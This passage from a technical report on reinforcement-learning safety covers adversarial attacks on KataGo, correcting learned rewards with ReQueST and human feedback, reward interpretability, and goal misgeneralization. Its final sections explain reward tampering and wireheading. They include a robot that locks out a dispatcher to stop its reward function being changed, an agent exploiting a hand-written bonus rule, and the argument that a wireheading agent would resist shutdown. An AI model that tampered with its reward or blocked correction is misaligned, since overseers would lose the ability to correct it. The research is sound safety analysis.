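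Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Like KataGo, the attacker used tree search, with its own network choosing its moves and KataGo's network predicting the replies. It started from random weights and trained against steadily harder opponents, moving through later versions of KataGo and then to versions that searched more.

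The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The table shows the second attacker's results against the original, unprotected KataGo. A visit is one simulation of the search.

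| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but search clearly didn't remove the weakness.

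The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network treats the group as safe when the group is close to capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

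In games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until near the end. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. Monitoring the confidence of KataGo's critic would have given almost no warning of the loss.

Search gave so little protection partly because it averages the values from its simulations. Suppose the critic gives 0.99 to every position in which the ring is still on the board, and one simulation in a hundred reaches the capture and scores 0. The average is still 0.98. It drops only when the capture is near enough for many simulations to reach it.

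Wang and colleagues also looked for the fault inside the network. They compared its activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. A few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. So people can partly trace an error in a critic to particular components. But the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the attacker had already found the weakness.

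### Attempts to repair the critic

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. A later version won all 50 test games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

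Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developer's continuing programme, which had by then added many more positions. In the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping patches, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The developer had suggested that the convolutional design might be to blame. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

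| Defended network | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | No ring; KataGo gives away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
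| After nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had added positions from the first two attacks in the table to its training before May 2024, but an attack using a larger ring still beat it. With a little search, the defender from the nine-round series reliably beat every attacker it had trained against. Training the separate attacker took less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train that defender. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play.

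The defences mostly lowered attackers' win rates against KataGo, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the victim searched more. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, attacks would take too much compute to find. Tseng and colleagues see a similar possibility but point to the compute required, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them in their nine-round series.

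KataGo remained easy to beat even after training on its known failures had corrected those errors. The retrained networks generalised poorly from one kind of ring of stones to another, whereas a human who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the idea to a ring of a different size. An engineer who repairs a faulty critic by adding its known failures to the training data therefore needs to test it on new failures, preferably from someone who is still trying to find them.

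Go also makes this repair unusually easy. Two copies of the program can play on from any position, and the rules determine who won, so producing correct labels takes only computing time. For a delivery robot's critic, each corrected example would need a real trial or a person's judgement.

Ordinary performance is a poor guide to how an agent will do against an opponent trained to beat it. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against such an opponent. The agent with search did better, although the researchers ran the test only once per defence.

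### An outside opponent and the agent's own search

An outside adversary, such as the attacker in Go, learns to win by steering its victim towards positions that the critic misjudges. The agent's own search can also exploit the critic's errors, even though it isn't designed to find them, as when TD-MPC2 overrates its own plans.

The attacker steered KataGo toward the losing positions, but KataGo's own search chose each move that built the ring, using a critic that rated the resulting positions as nearly won. The experiments are therefore partly relevant to agents without opponents, because they show that a superhuman agent's critic can be highly confident and badly wrong, and that search with a perfect simulator may not expose the error in time. They don't show how often an agent would reach such an error with nobody steering it.

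In KataGo, it probably happens rarely. KataGo predicted results much more accurately in games against itself than in games it lost to the attacker, even though search chose its moves in both. Self-play also tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because the opposing copy can exploit them and the losses become training data. Extra search also made KataGo harder to beat, which is the opposite of what should have happened if search mainly magnified the critic's errors.

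Accuracy in self-play is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because both sides use the same network. If its estimates don't reflect the danger to a ring, neither side attacks the ring, it survives, and the result matches the critic's estimate. An estimate of 99 per cent may even be about right against an opponent with the same blind spot, since a critic learns values for the behaviour in its training data.

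KataGo's search follows the real rules of Go, so a long enough simulation will reach the capture whatever the critic estimates. MuZero searches with a learned model, in which the capture might never happen. Schrittwieser and colleagues found no sign of this problem in ordinary games of Go. Even when searching for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, MuZero matched a program that used the true rules. In Atari games, the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues report that very large search trees can make MuZero play worse, and He and colleagues found that unguided search failed in two of the three environments they tested.

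Those results are more like the case of a robot with no opponent than the attacks on KataGo are. They show that search did badly in an inaccurate model, but not whether this was because it picked plans that the model or critic overrated. To find out, researchers would need to compare the gap between predicted and actual returns for the chosen plans with the gap for random plans, and repeat the comparison with larger searches. Engineers should run the same test before giving a deployed agent more simulations or reducing its policy network's influence on the search, because either change can lead the agent to plans that its critic has never scored.

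## Reading and correcting a learned reward: ReQueST and reward swapping

KataGo's developer could train the program against a weakness only after an attacker had found it. People can start earlier with an agent that has a world model, because they can examine its imagined futures before it acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). ReQueST searches the world model for behaviour that the reward predictor may have misjudged and asks a person to label it. This method and a later study by DeepMind are the best evidence in this report that people can correct a learned reward before it does harm.

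### Asking people about imagined behaviour

ReQueST is meant for a user who recognises good and dangerous situations but cannot write a reward function that covers them all. It has five steps:

1. The researchers train a world model on recorded behaviour, such as random actions. This step needs no rewards.
2. An optimiser searches for imagined trajectories that would be useful to label.
3. The user labels every step of those trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
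4. The researchers retrain the reward predictor on all the labels so far. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the predictor.
5. A planner acts in the real environment, choosing the actions with the highest total predicted reward. It has no critic.

The reward predictor consists of four networks, each of which estimates the probability of each label. The predicted reward is

$$\hat r = \sum_c p(c)\,R_c,$$

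where $p(c)$ is the four networks' average probability for label $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed number. In one task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10.

The search in step 2 maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the world model, and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST runs the search with four versions of $J$. Searching for high predicted reward finds behaviour that the predictor overrates. Searching for low predicted reward produces examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data. The third version favours trajectories unlike those already labelled, and the fourth favours steps on which the four networks disagree.

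Disagreement is the average KL divergence between each network's probabilities and the group's average. Suppose two networks give a step a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the other two give the opposite. The disagreement is then about 0.37. If all four give each outcome a 50 per cent chance, it is zero. The predicted reward is −4.5 in both cases, but the search would pass over the step in the second case because the networks all give the same probabilities.

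The setting $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectories are. At zero, the optimiser can join states that could never follow one another. At the other extreme, every state must be the one the world model predicts.

### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues used programs instead of people to supply the labels. In their navigation task, the agent moves across a square to reach a goal region without entering a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner and has to get around the trap.

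For comparison, the researchers trained reward predictors on labels for the agent's real behaviour in the training environment. The agent rarely went near the trap there, and these predictors recognised no unsafe states. Agents that used them failed 75 per cent of the time in the test. With ReQueST, the predictor recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap.

This success is weak evidence about learned world models, because the researchers wrote the rules of motion by hand. They also set $\lambda$ to zero, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. The optimiser could therefore produce a query about the trap without generating a path to it.

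The same task gives an example of a correction. The first labelled examples showed the agent moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the predictor extrapolated that going further in that direction was even better. The search for high predicted reward then produced states in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later searches found the goal. These high-reward queries may not have been essential, though, because when the researchers left out one type of query at a time, only removing the disagreement queries made the predictor less accurate on this task.

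A car-racing game was a harder test, with camera images and a learned world model much like Ha and Schmidhuber's. Here the researchers made every imagined state follow the world model's predictions, because freer trajectories were incomprehensible. ReQueST again beat the comparison methods. Leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road unless the search targeted such cases.

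ReQueST's advantage depends on the situation. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation agent from its usual starting corner, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour. Real behaviour is a good source of labels as long as the agent keeps meeting the same situations.

### A 3D arena and human labellers

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people and a more complex world. The agent sees an arena in first-person video and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the environment transmits the reward through the distance between two red blocks. A conventional agent receives whatever reward that distance indicates, so it changes its own reward if it bumps into a block.

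Contractors first explored the arena, with instructions not to fall off or touch the blocks. The researchers trained the world model on recordings of this exploration and used it to generate short clips of imagined behaviour. One contractor watched the clips and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its minimum near a hazard.

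| What people supplied | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 15,000 recordings | 160 |
| Curves for clips of random behaviour | 500 | 8 |
| Curves for clips with very high or low predicted reward | 200 | 2 |

Teaching the goal took only 10 of the 170 hours. Less may have been enough, since the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 curves. If this holds elsewhere, correcting a goal could take much less time than teaching an agent about its world.

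To choose actions, the agent imagines 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each. It carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted return, then plans again. Like the 2019 agent, it has no critic, so people can check every learned input to a plan's score by watching the imagined video alongside the predicted rewards.

Rahtz and colleagues compared the ReQueST agent with R2D2, an agent without a world model that learns from the true reward by trial and error. In the arena without walls, R2D2 eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning to stay away from the edge. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who slipped while exploring. An agent that acted at random ate one apple and fell off in about half of its episodes.

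In the version with the blocks, R2D2 pushed them as far apart as it could. This kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it barely attempted the task. The ReQueST agent was the only one that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. It learned its reward from people's curves, so moving the blocks gained it nothing. The contractors were told to mark closeness to a block as dangerous, so they did not have to discover that the blocks mattered. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach an agent to avoid a hazard they already know about.

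The agent did much worse when people used the three labels from 2019 instead of curves, barely managing to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward predictor had almost no examples of success. A curve also gives the predictor information from clips where the agent only gets closer to an apple.

It is less clear how much the second round of feedback contributed. All of the comparison agents received it, so the results do not show whether searching for suspiciously high rewards prevented any particular mistake.

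### Tracing a mistake to its source

Having a separate world model, planner and reward predictor helped the researchers explain failures. In one episode, an apple was in plain view but the agent turned and went the other way. The researchers examined the futures that the planner had rejected and found one in which the agent went to the apple, but the predicted reward had not responded to it. The fault was therefore in the reward predictor. In other cases it was in the world model, because imagined apples appeared and disappeared and the predicted reward fluctuated with them.

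One failure came from a rule that the researchers wrote. The curves assign reward for being near an apple, so an agent that followed them exactly would walk up to an apple and stay there. To make it eat, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looked back and did it again. An engineer who examined only the learned reward predictor could have missed this, because the predictor correctly gave a low reward once the apple was out of view.

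The study also did not achieve its main aim of showing before deployment that an agent was safe. In principle, the researchers could have run the agent entirely inside the world model, but the imagined video did not stay coherent for a full episode. The predictor's error on curves held back from training was a poor guide to the agent's performance, so they chose the predictor's training settings by testing agents in the environment that stood in for the real world. They acknowledge that this would not be an option in a real application.

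### Giving a world model a new reward

Correcting individual mistakes makes sense if the reward predictor is mostly right, but if the goal is wrong altogether, an engineer might prefer to replace the predictor and keep the world model. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues tested this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) with Plan2Explore, an agent they built on the first Dreamer.

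Plan2Explore starts without a task. Besides the world model, it trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. It therefore seeks out situations it has not yet learned about. Situations with random outcomes yield little reward once the networks have enough data, because all five learn to predict the same average.

The researchers then supply a reward function for a real task. They use it to label the agent's stored experience, train a new reward predictor on those labels, and train a new actor and critic on imagined rollouts. This requires no further steps in the environment.

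On a benchmark of 20 simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward from the start, and they outperformed it at making a one-legged robot hop. In a second experiment, the agent explored for only 1,000 episodes and then collected 100 to 150 more with the new reward. It eventually became competitive with Dreamer on every task tested.

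The swap saved real experience but not computation. The old actor and critic had learned to look for novelty, so new ones had to be trained from scratch. A planner without a critic, like the one in the 3D arena, needs no retraining after a swap. In either case, somebody has to supply the new reward. Sekar and colleagues had a program that could score every stored step, but if nobody can write such a program for a goal, people would have to label examples, as in ReQueST.

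An agent already trained for one task is a harder case. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its data to train it to run backward, flip forward and flip backward. It failed all three new tasks, doing about as well as an agent trained on data from random exploration. Plan2Explore did well on all three.

The researchers conclude that Dreamer had learned too little about the world outside its own task. The reward predictor may also have contributed. The reward for running backward is zero whenever the cheetah moves forward, so almost every step in Dreamer's data would get the same label, and a new predictor could learn very little from it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, but either problem would make a goal harder to correct, because the agent will usually have spent its training pursuing the wrong one. Jinke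 He and colleagues found a similar limit in MuZero, whose model was least accurate about behaviour that the agent avoided. An engineer who expects to change an agent's goal later would benefit from having it explore widely first.

### What a reward network responds to

Before replacing a reward predictor, an engineer would want to know what it rewards. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that this should be easier than working out what a policy does, just as a traveller in an unfamiliar city can know that a taxi is going to the airport without being able to predict its turns. They also expect agents' behaviour to become more complicated as agents get more capable, while human goals stay about as complicated. However, their own experiments show that even a simple goal can produce a strange reward network.

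In one study, researchers trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games, then examined them using saliency maps and counterfactual inputs. Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect the output, either by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel or by blurring one region at a time. Counterfactual inputs are images made by hand to test a guess about what the network has learned.

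In the first game, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which is either in the top left or the bottom right. The correct rule is to find the goal's position before the move and check whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency maps showed that the network made little use of the image from before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible after the move, which in this game happens only when the agent is standing on the block.

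The counterfactual images supported the guess. When the researchers removed the goal block, the network predicted a reward of almost 1. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of them, the prediction was close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it was well below 0.

This faulty network could still train a good agent. In a version of the game with two goal blocks, it predicted a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a block and a slightly negative reward elsewhere. Those values are wrong, but reaching a block still scored higher than being elsewhere, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The fault would be disastrous if the game contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would go straight to it.

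The maps gave a similarly mixed result for *Seaquest*, an Atari game. The reward network focused most on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point, so it could detect rewards without learning how the game works. In *Breakout*, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network focused on the ball instead. The table shows the scores of *Seaquest* agents trained with either the true reward or the reward learned with the display visible.

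| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score display visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score display hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the display made the predicted reward much noisier, but an agent trained on the learned reward still reached 58 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 41 per cent when the display was visible. Someone who saw only the saliency map would probably have expected the agent's score to collapse.

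The methods were good at showing what the networks responded to, but poor at showing whether those responses affected the agent's behaviour, because they treat every change in the output as equally important. Doubling all the rewards changes every output but leaves the best behaviour the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that could alter what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues also warn that the methods can give a false sense of security because they may miss faults.

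### Different rewards, same behaviour

Very different rewards can also favour exactly the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential shaping. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, each later state's $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so the $\Phi$ terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which comes from the starting state. The agent's actions cannot affect that term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

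Suppose the delivery robot is three steps from a customer, a delivery gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps remaining.

| Behaviour | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the customer | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 1.2, 1.1, 2.0 | 3.81 |
| Stands still for ever | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3.00 |

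Shaping raises both returns by exactly 3, so delivering is still better by 0.81, even though the shaped rewards may seem to give the robot points for standing still.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this fact to make learned rewards easier to read. They train a network to find the $\Phi$ that makes the reward as simple as possible, for instance by bringing most of its values close to zero, and then plot the simplified reward. The method needs only the outputs of the reward predictor, so the predictor can be any kind of network.

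The method worked well on rewards that the researchers had deliberately complicated. In a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal square, it recovered something close to the original reward from several shaped versions, including one with random shaping. It was less successful with learned rewards. On the grid, a reward network trained on comparisons between pairs of simulated trajectories still looked very noisy after simplification, as did one trained on demonstrations. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably shows real errors in the learned reward. If so, the method is useful even when the simplified reward is noisy, because it removes harmless complications and leaves the errors visible.

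Two rewards that are equivalent in theory may still produce different agents, because shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. Shaping can also affect a planner that looks only a limited number of steps ahead and has no critic, because nothing cancels the $\Phi$ of the last imagined state. In the 3D arena, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, that $\Phi$ would count for 37 per cent of its full size and could change which plan the planner chooses.

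Researchers can also compare two reward functions numerically. Jenner and Gleave discuss EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is useful for testing a learning method when the true reward is known. Engineers usually learn a reward because they cannot write down the true one. In that case, EPIC can show that two learned rewards differ, but not whether either is right.

### The actor and the critic can learn different goals

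All these methods examine the reward predictor. The critic also matters, especially in an agent like TD-MPC2, where it supplies most of a plan's score, but inspecting it may not reveal the agent's goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's critic and actor had learned different goals, neither of which was the intended one.

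Their agent plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin worth 10 points. The agent has an actor and a critic but no world model or reward head. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

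A test of what the critic had learned used 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Valuing the end of the level instead of the coin would have caused no errors in training, because reaching the wall there and reaching the coin were the same event.

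The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that shared the critic's goal should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training because nothing lay beyond the wall.

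This result also matters for agents with a world model, although applying it to them is an inference. A planner that relied on that critic would probably head for the wall and stay there. A Dreamer-type agent acts through its actor and would keep running, so an engineer who relied on its critic would wrongly predict what the agent would do. The reward head could also learn the wrong goal, because "coin" and "wall" would fit its training data equally well. The engineer should therefore test whichever networks choose the actions and compare the resulting behaviour with what the other networks predict.

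More varied training data reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

### Futures that nobody sees or can judge

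One objection to correcting an agent through its imagination is that people can correct only the futures they are shown, and only if they can tell that something is wrong. The evidence supports this objection, but how much it matters varies from case to case.

A world model that closely matches its training data can hide a fault in the learned reward. In the grid game, the reward network gave a reward whenever the goal block was missing, but in the training data the block disappeared only when the agent was on top of it. A realistic world model would generate only that case, and a person checking the rewards would find them all correct. The same would happen in CoinRun if every imagined coin were next to a wall. Lowering $\lambda$ in ReQueST lets the optimiser produce stranger images, but in the car-racing game people could not have understood them.

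The world model does not always need training data that includes unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their study after removing every recording that contained one, including the contractors' falls, and the deployed agent was about as safe as before. People had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent kept its distance. This works only if the agent passes through states that people can mark as bad before it reaches an unsafe one. There are no such states when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because the situation is safe until the gripper opens. For cases like this, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the world model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

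People also see only a small sample. If a contractor checks 100 clips of the agent's favourite plans and finds nothing wrong, about 3 per cent of such plans could still be faulty, since at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no faults about one time in twenty. The agent in the arena makes 18 plans in a full episode, so it would carry out at least one faulty plan in roughly 42 per cent of episodes. The search for high predicted reward makes faults easier to catch because it looks for the plans most likely to be overrated. In the 3D study it was also more powerful than the agent's own search, because it used gradients while the planner only compared 128 random sequences. Finding no faults in the clips it produces is therefore stronger evidence than finding none in a random sample, though the failed repairs of KataGo suggest that a new search may find new faults.

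The last condition is that people recognise what they see. The simulated users in the 2019 tests worked from the true reward, but the contractors in 2022 had to interpret blurry video. They were told to draw a value of zero if they could not tell what was happening, so a danger that the world model rendered badly would have counted as neutral. The researchers also had to find and correct badly drawn curves, which they did by training a small network on the curves and looking at those it fitted worst.

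Sharper video would solve part of this problem, but some outcomes are hard to judge however clearly people see them. Reddy and colleagues cite managing a city's public transport and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour, such as using other trained agents as assistants, but neither study tested this. Rahtz and colleagues are most concerned about reward tampering. Their contractors could avoid the red blocks because someone had told them what to look for, but a more capable system might find a way to tamper that no human would recognise.

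## Reward tampering: does a learned reward predictor cause wireheading?

People may fail to recognise a new form of tampering, so it would be safer to build agents that have no reason to tamper. Theorists have proposed several such designs, and a learned reward predictor can be part of one. The predictor does not cause wireheading by itself and can even prevent it. For example, a predictor that has learned to value deliveries may assign no value to a tampered signal. But this protection is fragile if the predictor keeps learning from a signal that the agent can tamper with.

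The term "wireheading" comes from experiments like one that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into rats' brains so that the rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an imaginary device that they call the delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program $d_t$ for the box, which turns the true observation $o^e_t$ into the one the agent receives:

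$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The idealised agents in this analysis consider every computable environment that fits their experience and plan perfectly, which no real computer could do.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 for ever. It does not even have to be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

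$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent needs to be about 67 per cent sure if it expects an average reward of 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if it expects 0.9.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box too. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it feeds itself the observations that count as success. The other gets points for predicting its observations, so it makes them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from invented observations.

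In a second scenario, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if its code is overwritten. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. A wireheading agent could therefore be harmful, because it would have a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off.

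### Scoring the future with the current reward function

The agent in the delusion box scores a future by the reward signal it expects to receive there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines an alternative using causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, rewards and other variables as points joined by arrows of cause and effect. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward it is maximising. Even when such a chain exists, the agent may not have the incentive.

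Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t).$$

It can raise this sum by changing $\Theta_t$, for instance by rewriting the code that computes its reward. The alternative, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves, is to maximise

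$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k).$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now. Suppose the delivery robot considers rewriting its reward function to give a million points for standing still. Its current function gives no points for standing still, so the plan scores zero.

This removes the incentive to increase reward by changing the reward function. It can leave an incentive to protect that function, because the robot's later decisions will follow whatever function it has then. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and currently gets 1 point for each step spent delivering parcels. After the third step, a dispatcher will come in and change its reward function so that it sorts parcels instead. The robot can lock the door, which takes one step. Scores under the current function are as follows.

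| How the robot plans | Locks the door | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that the change will make it sort parcels | 9 | 3 |
| Assumes that it will go on delivering either way | 9 | 10 |

A robot that foresees the change in its own behaviour locks the dispatcher out, while one that ignores the change leaves the door open because locking it would waste a step. The second robot still isn't cooperative, since it would block the door with a trolley if parking it there saved a step.

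Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that protects its current function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its function walks past the user and then collects diamonds, as intended. These behaviors are the best strategies under each design, not the results of training.

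The agent's incentive to ignore or protect a reward function therefore depends on how it plans. Protecting the function is useful against accidents but harmful when the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues also have to assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if people or other machines could read the function, since the agent might then change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

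### False observations

A fixed reward function can still receive false information. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Scoring future outcomes with the current reward function would not prevent this, because the car has not changed that function. An unchangeable reward module, such as LeCun's cost module, would have the same weakness unless something also protected its inputs.

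The remedy Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. If the delivery robot tapes a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera, the image shows a delivery, but the robot's memory records that it taped the photograph there. A reward function that takes this memory into account can withhold the reward.

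The beliefs have to be accurate for this to work. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that inaccurate models cause simpler failures anyway, such as someone trying to dry their hair with a pistol they mistook for a hair dryer. The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may have an incentive to seek states that produce those beliefs.

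### Learning a goal from an unreliable signal

If engineers cannot write down the right reward function, they may want the agent to keep learning it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what people want. The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each possible utility function $u$, which assigns a value to every state. After receiving a reward, it gives more weight to the functions that predicted that reward.

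This alone does not help prevent wireheading. If the delivery robot wires its sensor to read 1, it will treat the reading as evidence that its owner values idle robots with wired sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind assigns every action the same value as a standard reinforcement-learning agent does.

They therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways of predicting a reward. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will read $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the state is really worth $r$, given what the agent believes about its owner's wishes. It may take an action only if

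$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner is happy for it to leave parcels with neighbours, which would make doing so worth 1, and a 50 per cent chance that it is worth 0. It also expects the sensor to read 1 half the time, so the two probabilities match and the robot is allowed to try leaving a parcel. If it wires the sensor to read 1, that reading is certain, but the robot thinks there is only a small chance that its owner wants this. The probabilities differ, so the robot is not allowed to do it, and nobody has to give it a list of forbidden ways to tamper.

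Under this restriction, the value of an action $a$ simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer includes the sensor reading. The agent can still learn from a reading after it arrives, but it cannot make an action score higher by controlling the reading.

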